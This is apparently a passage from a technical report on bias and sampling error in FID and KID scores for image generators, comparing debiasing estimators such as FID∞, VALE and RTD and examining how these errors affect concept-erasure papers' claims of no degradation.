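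Spacing the sample sizes evenly in $n$ worked better than spacing them evenly in $1/n$, because even spacing in $1/n$ puts most of the points at small sample sizes, where the scores are noisier. The paper also recommends Sobol sequences, which spread a generator's random inputs more evenly than ordinary random numbers do. With StyleGAN, a face generator, using Sobol sequences lowered the standard deviation of the plug-in FID at 50,000 images from 0.041 to 0.035.

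Wright and Ommer (2022) built the correction into their own metric, *ArtFID*, which scores programs that repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork. The corrected version performed slightly better than the uncorrected one. This is only mild support for the correction, because they judged the score by how well it ranked 13 methods, and a bias shared by all the methods would not affect a ranking.

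Extrapolation makes the estimate somewhat noisier. For Gaussian data, Chen and colleagues calculate that the 15-point recipe has about 34% more variance than a plug-in estimate from the whole pool. This increase is worth accepting when the bias is much larger than the noise.

A more serious problem is that the points may not lie on a straight line. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two Gaussian distributions in 5,000 dimensions with a true distance of 5, using 100,000 samples. Over 50 trials, the plug-in estimate averaged 37.9. The straight-line extrapolation averaged −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. Both estimates varied little between trials, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.03.

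The smallest subset in that test had 5,000 samples, one per dimension. With so few, the terms of order $1/n^2$ and higher are large, and the curve bends upwards as $1/n$ grows. A straight line fitted to this curve is too low at $1/n=0$. An evaluator would at least see from the negative result that something had gone wrong, but if the true distance had been 50, the same procedure would have given a believable figure in the thirties.

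### VALE: fitting a curve instead of a line

Chen and colleagues generalize FID∞ by including more terms of the bias. They show that for Gaussian embeddings the average plug-in estimate is

$$\mathrm{FID}+\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{a_2}{n^2}+\dots+\frac{a_k}{n^k},$$

plus a remainder of order $1/n^{k+1}$. A straight line removes only the first of the bias terms. A quadratic in $1/n$ removes the first two, and a polynomial of degree $k$ removes the first $k$. In the 5,000-dimensional test, replacing the line with a quadratic changed the estimate from −9.1 to 6.9, and a cubic gave 4.8.

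The method is called Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation (VALE), and the version that fits a polynomial of degree 2 is VALE₂. VALE also gives larger subsets more weight. The variance of a plug-in score is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so a score from 50,000 images should influence the fit more than one from 5,000, but an ordinary fit weights them equally. The weights depend only on the sample sizes, so the evaluator can calculate them before generating any images.

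A higher degree can make the estimate worse, because a more flexible curve follows the noise in the scores more closely and its height at $1/n=0$, outside the range of the data, becomes less certain. In tests with real image generators, the error of unweighted fits rose sharply beyond degree 4. Weighting reduced the typical error by 17% to 26%, depending on the embedding network, and a better choice of sample sizes reduced it by another 6% to 12%.

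### Relative Taylor Debiasing

The third correction, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), also comes from Chen and colleagues. It avoids most of the bias by never multiplying a sampling error by itself.

In the pass-rate example from the beginning of the report, squaring the measured difference between two equally good models gave a biased estimate. The developer can remove the bias by splitting each model's items into two halves, measuring the difference between the models in each half, and multiplying the two differences. The errors in the two halves are independent and each averages 0, so their product also averages 0. The resulting estimate is unbiased, although it can be negative.

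RTD does the same for the covariance part of FID, where the large bias arises:

1. It uses some of the images to make a rough estimate of the generator's covariance matrix, called the pilot.
2. It writes the true covariance as the pilot plus an unknown correction, and expands FID in powers of that correction. The constant term depends only on the pilot and the reference, so RTD can compute it exactly.
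3. It estimates the other terms from the remaining images. For the quadratic term it splits these images into two batches, estimates the correction separately from each, and combines the two estimates. The cubic term needs three batches, and so on.
4. It adds up the terms, stopping after a number that grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

A small bias remains because the sum leaves out the higher terms. RTD also keeps the plug-in formula for the difference of means, which adds a bias of at most about $d/n$. In the 5,000-dimensional test, RTD's estimates averaged 4.90 for a true value of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.12. They were noisier than the other methods' estimates, but their average was by far the closest to the true value.

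The table gives the error rates, without constant factors, that Chen and colleagues proved for Gaussian embeddings. The last column shows how fast the number of images must grow with the number of features to keep the error the same.

| Estimator | Error with $n$ images and $d$ features | Images needed grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^2/n$ | $d^2$ |
| FID∞ | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ |
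| VALE, degree $k$ | $\sqrt{d/n}+d^{k+2}/n^{k+1}$ | $d^{(k+2)/(k+1)}$ |
| RTD | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ |

The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ reflects noise and appears in every row, and the second term is the bias. No estimator can have a better rate than RTD's. To prove this, Chen and colleagues construct two generators whose true FIDs differ by more than twice the permitted error, but whose outputs are so similar that $n$ samples are not enough to tell them apart reliably.

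The rates also imply that FID∞ can in principle have a larger bias than the plug-in estimate it is meant to correct, because $d^3/n^2$ is larger than $d^2/n$ when $d$ is large compared with $n$. RTD has a similar weakness that the table does not show. Its rate holds only if the pilot is already a fairly good estimate of the covariance, which requires considerably more images than features.

### How the estimators performed on ImageNet

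Chen and colleagues compared the methods on seven image generators trained on ImageNet, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. They generated 550,000 images with each and used the first 300,000 to compute a proxy for the true FID, which is unknown. They divided the other 250,000 into five blocks of 50,000 and applied every estimator to each block, or to part of it for the smaller sample sizes. The table gives the median absolute error over the five blocks, averaged over the seven generators, with Inception embeddings and RTD as the proxy.

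| Images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE₂ | VALE₃ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The plug-in error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as expected from the theory. At 10,000 images, it is larger than the FID of any of the seven generators (0.33 to 1.96, as estimated with the proxies), so most of the plug-in score is bias. Even at 50,000 images, the bias is larger than the FID of the best generator.

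All the corrections help a great deal with 30,000 images or more. VALE₂ is the most reliable across the whole range, and with 10,000 images it is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD is the most accurate with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000. In this experiment, RTD used 60% of the images for the pilot, so with 10,000 images it had only about three pilot images per feature. Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes the higher terms of the expansion unstable.

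RTD's error of 0.49 at 20,000 images is more likely to mislead an evaluator than an FID that is off by 102, because the smaller error leaves a plausible score. An evaluator who isn't sure whether there are enough images for RTD can also compute VALE₂ and check whether the two agree. Each method takes at most about two seconds on the hardware used in the experiment, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the images.

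The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. At 50,000 images, RTD's error is only about 0.025 smaller than VALE₂'s, and both errors vary by about 0.04 across generators. The sample sizes for VALE were also tuned on other images from the same seven generators, so VALE may do somewhat worse on a new generator.

Changing the embedding network does not remove the bias. With DINOv2, which agreed better with human judges in the experiment by Stein and colleagues, the plug-in error at 50,000 images was 6.94, and VALE₂ reduced it to 1.26. DINOv2 distances are on a different scale, with the generators' distances from real images ranging from about 40 to 211. With CLIP embeddings, the plug-in error was 0.23, and RTD reduced it to 0.06.

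All of these errors are measured against a proxy, which is itself an estimate. An estimator that shares the proxy's error would look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at 50,000 images with two other proxies computed from the same 300,000 images.

| Proxy | Plug-in error | FID∞ error | VALE₂ error | RTD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
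| FID∞ | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| RTD | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The estimators rank in the same order whichever proxy is used, even the one that should most favour the plug-in estimate. The FID∞ and RTD proxies differ by only 0.01 on average, although the two methods correct the bias in different ways. The plug-in proxy differs from RTD's by 0.12, which is about the bias that would remain at 300,000 images if it shrinks as $1/n$. The debiased proxies are therefore probably more accurate, but an error common to both would not show up in this comparison.

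The row for 10,000 images is especially relevant to claims of no degradation, because several of the erasure studies described earlier computed FID on 10,000 captions. The bias for Stable Diffusion's images may differ from that for the ImageNet generators' images, but if it is similar, three or four points of the 17.87 that Komaei Koma and colleagues measured for the unedited model are bias. Subtracting the original model's score from the edited model's may not remove all of this bias, because the two models' biases need not be equal.

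### Gaussian embeddings and a known reference

The proofs of the error rates assume that the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, but Inception embeddings are not. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that they are never negative and that about 2% of their components are typically exactly zero. The theoretical rates are therefore only a guide to how the estimators behave on images.

The corrections depend less on this assumption. The Taylor argument behind FID∞ requires only that FID be a smooth function of averages, whatever the distribution of the features. The batches in RTD give independent, unbiased estimates of the covariance for other distributions too. This may be why the methods work well on ImageNet even though the assumption is violated there. The ImageNet experiment is better evidence for using them than the theorems are, though it covers only seven generators and one dataset.

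The theory also assumes that the evaluator knows the mean and covariance of the reference distribution. This fits the usual practice of comparing every generator with one fixed set of photographs, as long as that set is the target. If the photographs are meant to represent a wider population, they add their own bias, which generating more images does not reduce.

The assumption fails when an evaluator computes FID between the original and edited models, as Sun and colleagues and *TRCE* do, because both distributions are unknown and both samples contribute bias. Chen and colleagues leave this case aside for simplicity. The Taylor argument still applies, so an evaluator could reduce the number of images in both sets together and extrapolate, but the ImageNet experiment does not show how accurate that would be.

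Bias matters most in this comparison because, if the edit changed nothing, the true distance is 0 and the whole score is bias. In the single-feature example, sampling both sides doubled the bias from $1.5/n$ to $3/n$. If the same happens with Inception embeddings, two sets of 10,000 images from one unedited generator could have a measured FID of about 7. Interpreting a score of 7 between an original and an edited model would therefore require knowing the score between two fresh sets of images from the original.

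## When bias cancels between two models, and when it hides a degradation

Most claims of no degradation rest on the difference between two scores. If both scores are too high by 3.5 points, the difference is still right. But if an edit makes the model worse and also lowers the bias in its score, the measured degradation is smaller than the true one, and can look like no change or even an improvement.

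With $n$ images, the plug-in FID is too high by about $C/n$ on average, where $C$ depends on the model. Subtracting the original model's score from the edited model's gives, apart from random error,

$$\text{measured change}\approx\text{true change}+\frac{C_{\text{edited}}-C_{\text{original}}}{n}.$$

If the embeddings are Gaussian and the evaluator knows the reference distribution exactly, the expansion that Chen and colleagues derived gives a formula for $C$:

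$$C=\mathrm{Tr}(B)+\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i+\sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

Here $B$ is the covariance of the generated images' embeddings, and the $\lambda_i$ combine the spread of these embeddings with that of the real images' embeddings. If the two covariance matrices have the same axes, $\lambda_i$ is the generated images' standard deviation along axis $i$ times the real images'. Every term gets smaller when the generated images become less varied, so an edit that reduces diversity also reduces the bias. If the edit multiplies all the generated images' standard deviations by 0.9, the last two terms, which normally make up nearly all of $C$, fall by exactly 10%.

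### A loss of diversity that looks like an improvement

Suppose the real images' embeddings have 2,048 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original model matches this distribution exactly. An edit to the model leaves the means unchanged but reduces every standard deviation to 0.9, so its images are too similar to one another. Each feature adds $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$ to the true FID, which rises from 0 to 20.5.

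The table shows the average plug-in scores, calculated with a series that Chen and colleagues use for a similar case.

| Images per model | Original's score | Edited model's score | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 222.6 | 220.8 | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 107.9 | 117.6 | +9.7 |
| 50,000 | 21.1 | 39.5 | +18.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20.5 | +20.5 |

With 10,000 images the evaluator sees less than half of the damage, and with 5,000 the damaged model scores better than the perfect one.

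For $d$ features and standard deviations reduced to $s$, the measured change is, to first order,

$$d(1-s)^2-\frac{(1-s)\,d^2}{4n}.$$

The first term is the true worsening and the second is the fall in bias. They cancel when $n=d/(4(1-s))$, which is 5,120 images in this example. Including the smaller terms raises this to about 5,400.

Smaller losses of spread are easier to hide, because halving the loss divides the rise in true FID by four but only halves the fall in bias. If the edit reduces the standard deviations by 1% instead of 10%, the true FID rises by 0.2, but the measured FID falls by about 0.9 with 10,000 images. The edited model scores worse on average only with more than 51,000 images.

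Real embeddings are far from this example, and Chen and colleagues measured a bias of about 3.6 points at 10,000 images, not 108. The same reasoning still gives a rough limit on how much damage from a uniform loss of spread could be hidden by the fall in bias. Let $b$ be the original model's bias and $T$ the sum of its feature variances, and suppose again that the model matches the reference. Reducing every standard deviation by a fraction $\delta$ raises the true FID by $\delta^2T$ and lowers the bias by about $\delta b$. The two cancel when $\delta=b/T$, which hides a worsening of $b^2/T$.

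The formula for $C$ implies that $b/T$ is at most about $d/(4n)$, whatever the variances and correlations. That is 5% for 2,048 features and 10,000 images, so a bias of 3.6 points can hide a worsening of at most about 0.2 points. A larger loss of spread would raise the score, but by less than the true worsening. A 10% loss, for example, would make the worsening look about 0.36 points smaller than it is. These limits assume Gaussian embeddings and an edit that shrinks every feature equally. An edit that narrows only some features could hide more. Still, the limits suggest that the reversal in the table is largely due to its unrealistically large bias.

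Differential bias can also make a harmless edit look damaging. If an edit makes the images more varied, the bias rises, and the measured FID can get worse even though the true FID has not changed.

An unbiased estimator can still miss a loss of diversity. *What FID Hides* reports simulations in which only the spread of the data shrinks. With 100 features and 1,000 samples, FID had a power of only 0.75 to detect a 5% shrinkage. KID is unbiased, but with 100 samples its power stayed below 0.25 for every shrinkage from 5% to 25%.

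### Cases in which the worse model scores better

Bińkowski and colleagues give two examples in which bias reverses a ranking. In the first, which has a single feature, one model matches the reference exactly and the other has a standard deviation of $1-1/n$ instead of 1, where $n$ is the number of images. The second model has a true FID of $1/n^2$, but its average estimated FID is lower than the perfect model's for every $n$ of 2 or more. With 100 images, its true FID is 0.0001 higher and its average estimate is about 0.00015 lower. These differences are tiny, but they show that a reversal does not require many features or a complicated distribution.

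The second example is closer to actual use. It has 2,048 features and sets all negative values to zero, to resemble Inception embeddings. The table gives the true FIDs of the two models and their average scores over 100 trials.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True FID | 1123.0 | 1114.8 | Model 2 |
| Score with 50,000 images | 1133.7 | 1136.2 | Model 1 |
| Score with 100,000 images | 1128.0 | 1126.4 | Model 2 |

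With 50,000 images the ranking was wrong in all 100 trials, and the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the measurement would have made an evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100,000 images the ranking was right every time, but the measured gap was 1.6 points instead of 8.2.

Diversity again explains the result, because Model 1's features have about a sixth of the variance of Model 2's. At 50,000 images, Model 1's bias is 10.7 points, compared with 21.4 for Model 2. However, Bińkowski and colleagues chose these distributions to produce a reversal. Both models are extremely bad, with FIDs above 1,100, and the true gap between them is less than 1% of either score. The example proves that a reversal can happen at a standard sample size, but it is not evidence that reversals are common.

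*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* looked for the same problem in trained generators by plotting FID against $1/n$ for several GANs. The slopes, which equal $C$, differed greatly. Much of this difference may come from the data, because most of the models generate different kinds of images, such as faces or ImageNet objects. The paper acknowledges that the models are not directly comparable.

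Its second test, which compared two GANs trained independently with the same architecture, avoids this weakness. One GAN scored better at one sample size, the two were about equal at another, and the other scored better at a third. This reversal is real, but two training runs of one architecture are likely to have close true scores, and a small difference in bias is then enough to swap their ranking.

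The paper concludes that nobody should compare generators by their FID at a fixed number of images. This advice is too strong if most generators have nearly equal biases, and the paper does not measure how often the kind of comparison developers make would give the wrong result.

### How much the bias varies between real generators

The ImageNet experiment by Chen and colleagues allows a better estimate, because its seven generators share a training dataset. The table gives the average plug-in error with Inception embeddings and its standard deviation across the generators. The last column is that standard deviation times $\sqrt2$, which is the typical difference in bias between two of them.

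| Images | Average error | Standard deviation across generators | Typical difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

At 10,000 images, subtracting one generator's score from another's therefore removes about 95% of the bias. The generators differ in type and resolution, from 64 to 512 pixels. An edited model is usually much more like its original than these generators are like one another, so its bias should usually cancel at least as well.

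The remaining 0.19 matters more when the true scores are closer together. Chen and colleagues' best estimates of the seven true FIDs are 0.33, 0.64, 1.13, 1.58, 1.75, 1.94 and 1.96. With 10,000 images, bias is unlikely to change the order of the first three but could easily reorder the last four. With 50,000 images, differential bias would be a serious concern only for the last two.

The seven generators are all good models with low FIDs, so the experiment does not test edits that make a model much less varied. The bias may also vary more across generators with other embeddings. With CLIP embeddings, the average error at 10,000 images was 1.21 and the standard deviation across generators was 0.22, or 18% of the average, compared with 4% for Inception and 3% for DINOv2.

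These figures are useful for interpreting the study of nudity erasure by Komaei Koma and colleagues, which used 10,000 captions. The edits FMN and RECE scored 0.16 and 0.09 better than the original model, which is no more than the typical difference in bias between two ImageNet generators. Gaps this small don't show that the edits improved the model, even before allowing for random error. EraseDiff scored 55 points worse than the original, too much for any plausible difference in bias to explain.

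A change in how a developer runs a model raises the same question. Khan (2026), in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, tested image generators that start from pure noise and normally remove it step by step. Letting the noise level rise again during generation worsened FID by 1.31 for one model and by 0.04 for another, and changed it by −0.003 for a third. Khan treats the last figure as indistinguishable from zero with 25,000 images. If biases vary in this setting as they do on ImageNet, the difference in bias between two unrelated generators would typically be less than 0.1, so the increase of 1.31 is much too large to come from bias. The increase of 0.04 could come from bias, though two ways of running the same model probably have very similar biases.

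Differential bias is therefore a serious concern when an edit may have changed the diversity of the images, or when a claim depends on a few tenths of a point. For example, a safety edit may make a model produce nearly the same harmless picture for many different prompts. In either case, a developer can compare debiased scores, or repeat the plug-in comparison with several times as many images and see whether the difference changes. If the edit has left diversity roughly the same and the measured change is several points, plug-in scores from equal numbers of images usually show its direction and approximate size.

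### Comparing scores from different numbers of images

The bias cancels poorly if the two scores come from different numbers of images. In the ImageNet experiment, going from 10,000 to 30,000 images would make an unchanged generator appear to improve by about 2.5 points, which is 13 times the typical difference in bias between two generators at 10,000 images. Bińkowski and colleagues call it "trivial" to reverse a ranking in this way.

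The error is easy to make when a developer takes the original model's score from an earlier paper. Concept-erasure papers such as *FlowErase-OPD* use both 10,000 and 30,000 images. If the published score comes from 10,000 images and the developer tests the edited model on 30,000, the edit could worsen the true FID by 2 points and still seem to improve it. If the sample sizes were reversed, a harmless edit would seem to do damage. Published scores for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 differ by about this much, from 14.04 in *MACE* to 16.70 in the AdvUnlearn paper, which used 10,000 captions. A threefold difference in the number of images would be enough to explain most of that gap, though other differences in procedure may contribute.

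Unequal sample sizes can also mislead within a single study. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) evaluates medical images separately for each combination of demographic characteristics, and the rarest combinations have fewer than 100 images. To measure the effect of sample size alone, the researchers kept the generator, the group and the pool of images fixed and computed FID on smaller and smaller subsets, using embeddings from RadImageNet, a network trained on medical scans. FID was 12.3% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25.1% higher with 60. At 50 images the median increase was 29%, while KID on the same images did not show this inflation. Without this check, the model would have seemed to draw rare groups worse than common ones even if it drew them all equally well. Drawing the same number of images from every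 group avoids the problem but discards most of the data for the common ones.

Using few images is less harmful if every score in the comparison uses the same number. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which presents a concept-erasure method, reports its main FID results on 10,000 images but used only 500 to choose two of the method's settings. It describes the resulting discrepancies in FID as slight, but they can be large with so few images. In *What FID Hides*, two sets of 512 real photographs had an FID of 58.6. Scores from the tuning experiment are therefore not comparable with those from the main results. But the researchers recomputed the tuning scores with 10,000 images and found the same trends. FID fell steadily from 4.56 to 2.60 as one setting varied, and rose from 2.67 to 3.15 as the other did. The recheck supports their choice of settings much better than the original 500 images could.

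## KID and other kernel distances: no bias, but variance

An evaluator can avoid FID's bias by using a kernel distance instead, because there is a way to estimate one without squaring any sampling error. For a kernel $k(x,y)$, the squared MMD between an original model $P$ and an edited model $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent images from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent images from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarities within each model's output, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two. If the models have the same output distribution, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

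KID uses the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}+1\right)^3,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, 2,048 for Inception. With $u=x\cdot y/d$, this multiplies out to $1+3u+3u^2+u^3$. The term in $u$ compares the average of each feature, the term in $u^2$ compares the averages of products of two features, and the term in $u^3$ those of three. The true KID is a weighted sum of the squared differences in these averages.

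With $m$ images from one model and $n$ from the other, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This kind of average over sets of distinct observations is a U-statistic. The first two sums leave out each image's similarity with itself. The plug-in estimate includes these self-similarities and divides by $m^2$ and $n^2$ instead.

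### A calculation with two images per model

Suppose each image has one feature, which is always 0 or 1. The similarity of two images is $(1+1)^3=8$ if the feature is 1 in both, and 1 otherwise. Both models produce 0 and 1 equally often, so the true distance is zero. The evaluator generates two images from each model.

If one model gives 0 and 1 and the other gives 1 and 1, the similarities within the two sets are 1 and 8. The four similarities between the sets are 1, 1, 8 and 8, which average 4.5. The U-statistic is $1+8-2\times4.5=0$. The table covers every possible outcome.

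| The two sets | Probability | U-statistic | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {0, 1} | 1/4 | −3.5 | 0 |
| {0, 0} and {1, 1} | 1/8 | 7 | 7 |
| {0, 1} and a set of two equal values | 1/2 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Both {0, 0} or both {1, 1} | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 1.75 |

The U-statistic is unbiased, but the plug-in estimate is too high on average because it includes each image's similarity to itself. An image is more similar to itself than to another image from the same model, on average, so these self-similarities inflate the first two terms. The third term compares only images from different models, so it doesn't offset the increase.

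When the true distance is zero, an unbiased estimator must average zero, so if it is sometimes positive it must sometimes be negative. A negative KID is therefore not a mistake. Replacing negative values with zero brings back a bias, here of 0.875. Taking the square root after this replacement gives an average of 0.33, which is also too high. When the true distance is well above zero, the square root is instead slightly too low on average.

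Software does not always use the unbiased formula. MMEditing, an image-editing toolkit, includes both versions, and seqme, a toolkit for evaluating generated sequences, uses the biased one by default.

### Images generated from the same prompts and seeds

The U-statistic is unbiased only if the two sets of images are independent. Evaluators often run the original and edited models on the same prompts with the same sampling seeds. If the edit changed nothing, the two sets are identical, and in the example the estimate is −3.5 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is −1.75, so pairing makes the models look closer than they are.

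Leaving out the similarity between each image and its counterpart, $k(x_i,y_i)$, fixes this. An edit that changes nothing then scores exactly zero. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025) discusses this version for independent samples, where it is unbiased, like the usual estimator, but very slightly noisier. It remains unbiased for paired images as long as the pairs are independent of one another.

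### Two kinds of sampling error

For two independent samples of $n$ images each, Wei and colleagues show that the version without the $k(x_i,y_i)$ terms has variance

$$\frac{4}{n}\,\langle\Delta,(C_P+C_Q)\Delta\rangle+\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\lVert C_P+C_Q\rVert^2.$$

Here $\Delta=\mu_P-\mu_Q$ is the difference between the models' average feature vectors under the kernel, and $C_P$ and $C_Q$ are the covariances of the individual images' feature vectors. The first term depends on how much those vectors vary in the direction of $\Delta$. When the models differ, this term usually dominates, so the standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If the models are the same, $\Delta$ is zero and only the second term remains, so the standard error shrinks as $1/n$.

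With the simpler kernel $k(x,y)=x\cdot y$, the difference is easy to calculate because the squared MMD is the squared distance between the means. The table is for two independent normal features with variance 1.

| True squared distance | Standard error, 1,000 images per model | Standard error, 10,000 images per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

The shape of the error also changes. When the models differ, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples. When they are the same, the estimate in this example behaves like

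$$\frac{2}{n}\left(V_1^2+V_2^2-2\right),$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent standard normal variables. With 1,000 images it is almost never below −0.004, is negative 63% of the time, and is occasionally much higher. A one-sided test that assumed a normal distribution would give a false alarm about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Bińkowski and colleagues describe KID estimates as asymptotically normal, which is wrong in the case that matters most for a claim of no degradation.

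A permutation test does not need this assumption. The evaluator pools the images, divides them at random into two groups, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times to see how large the distance gets by chance. If the images are paired, the evaluator instead swaps the two members of randomly chosen pairs.

### Comparing the models directly or through photographs

The smaller error near zero is a good reason to compute KID between the original and edited models instead of comparing each with photographs. With two features again, suppose the photographs have mean (0, 0), the original model (0.5, 0) and the edited model (0.5, $\eta$). The edit moves the mean at right angles to the line from the photographs to the original model, so it adds only $\eta^2$ to the squared distance from the photographs. The squared distance between the two models is also $\eta^2$, but it can be estimated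 with much less error.

With 1,000 images from each source, the change in distance from the photographs has a standard error of about 0.045, so the shift $\eta$ must be about 0.30 for the change to be twice its standard error. The direct comparison has a standard error of about 0.004, so a shift of 0.09 is enough. With 100,000 images, the required shifts are about 0.095 and 0.009. If the edit instead moves the average straight towards or away from the photographs, the two comparisons are about equally sensitive.

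An evaluator who still wants to measure the change in distance from photographs needs a standard error for the difference between two KIDs that share the same photographs. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland, 2019) improves on an earlier method that dropped the lower-order terms of the variance, which are the only terms left when the two distributions being compared are the same.

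### The standard deviation that software reports

Computing KID takes time proportional to the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommended averaging several estimates from small subsets. Current software does this. By default, Lightning AI's *Kernel Inception Distance* metric draws 100 random subsets of 1,000 images and returns the mean and standard deviation of the 100 scores. Mimicry, a library for training GANs, prints the result as mean ± standard deviation.

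That standard deviation measures how much KID varies between subsets, though it is easy to mistake for the standard error of the mean score. Suppose each set has $n$ images and the evaluator draws subsets of $m$ without replacement. If the distributions differ, the standard deviation over subsets is about $\sqrt{n/m-1}$ times the standard error of a KID computed from all the images. If they are the same, the factor is about $\sqrt{(n/m)^2-1}$. The table gives both factors for subsets of 1,000.

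| Images on each side | Factor if the distributions differ | Factor if they are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| 25,000 | 4.9 | 25 |

With 25,000 images, the reported standard deviation greatly exaggerates the uncertainty in the score. With 1,000 images, every subset is the entire set, so the standard deviation is zero no matter how noisy the score is. Drawing with replacement does not solve this, because a subset can then contain the same image twice, which brings comparisons of an image with itself back into the estimate.

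Dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ is also wrong. The result reflects only the randomness in choosing subsets, and an evaluator could make it as small as they liked by drawing more subsets from the same images.

Averaging KID over subsets also loses precision. With 25,000 images and the default settings, the average is about 11% noisier than a single KID computed from all the images if the distributions differ, but 2.7 times as noisy if they are the same. A single KID from all the images is therefore better for comparing an edited model with its original.

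### An example from 2026: differences in the second decimal

In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed 2,072 celebrities, art styles and characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4. To choose their method's settings, they erased 50 celebrities and measured KID on about 1,000 COCO captions. The table shows some of the results from their supplement.

| What they varied | KID as printed |
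|---|---|
| Principal components used to describe a concept: 16, 32, 64, 128 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 |
| Sub-networks active at once: 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 |
| Share of a concept's distribution to erase: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12 |
| Noise added to the weights: 0.00002, 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.29, 37.2 |

These values are KID multiplied by 100, so 0.06 stands for 0.0006. Another table in the supplement multiplies KID by 1,000. Both tables contain the value 0.29, which means a KID of 0.0029 in the first and 0.00029 in the second.

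The reference set is probably images from the original model, because that model has a dash instead of a KID and the supplement describes the measurement as a check for changes in the images that the original model generates. If so, these scores measure the distance between the two models.

The tables have no error bars, but Bińkowski and colleagues' results on bedroom photographs give a rough idea of the noise. For held-out photographs, the mean and standard deviation of the KID over subsets of 1,000 both rounded to 0.000, so the standard deviation was below 0.0005, or 0.05 on the scale used by Seo and colleagues. COCO scenes are more varied than bedrooms, so their KID may be noisier. But if every version of the method used the same captions and seeds, much of the noise would be common to all of them, and the differences between scores would be more reliable than the individual scores.

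The noise could be anywhere from much smaller than 0.01 to several times larger, so the smallest differences cannot support a conclusion. Seo and colleagues say that one component of their network slightly improves preservation, based in part on a fall in KID from 0.07 to 0.06. Before rounding, that fall could have been close to zero. As the number of active sub-networks changes, the scores rise and fall without a clear pattern, as they would if the differences were noise.

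Larger differences are more convincing. The rise from 0.06 to 0.29 with more added noise is several times the bedroom figure, and the CLIP score on the same captions fell from 30.87 to 29.35. The rise from 0.04 to 0.12 in the third row is less certain on its own, but the share of other celebrities that a face detector recognised fell from 90.0% to 82.5% over the same range, which makes real damage more likely.

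The formula also affects whether 0.06 is close to "no change". Suppose an image's similarity to itself is 0.5 higher than the average similarity between two images. With 1,000 images per model, the plug-in estimate would be 0.10 too high on this scale if the samples were independent. If the images shared prompts and seeds, the U-statistic would be 0.10 too low for an edit that changed nothing. Either bias would be larger than most of the scores in the table.

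### CMMD and the choice of kernel and embedding

In 2024 Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which replaces Inception with CLIP and the cubic kernel with a Gaussian one. CLIP was trained on a large collection of captioned images, so its embeddings should reflect more of what a picture shows than Inception's. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID sometimes contradicted human raters and that distorting the images sometimes improved FID, while CMMD behaved consistently.

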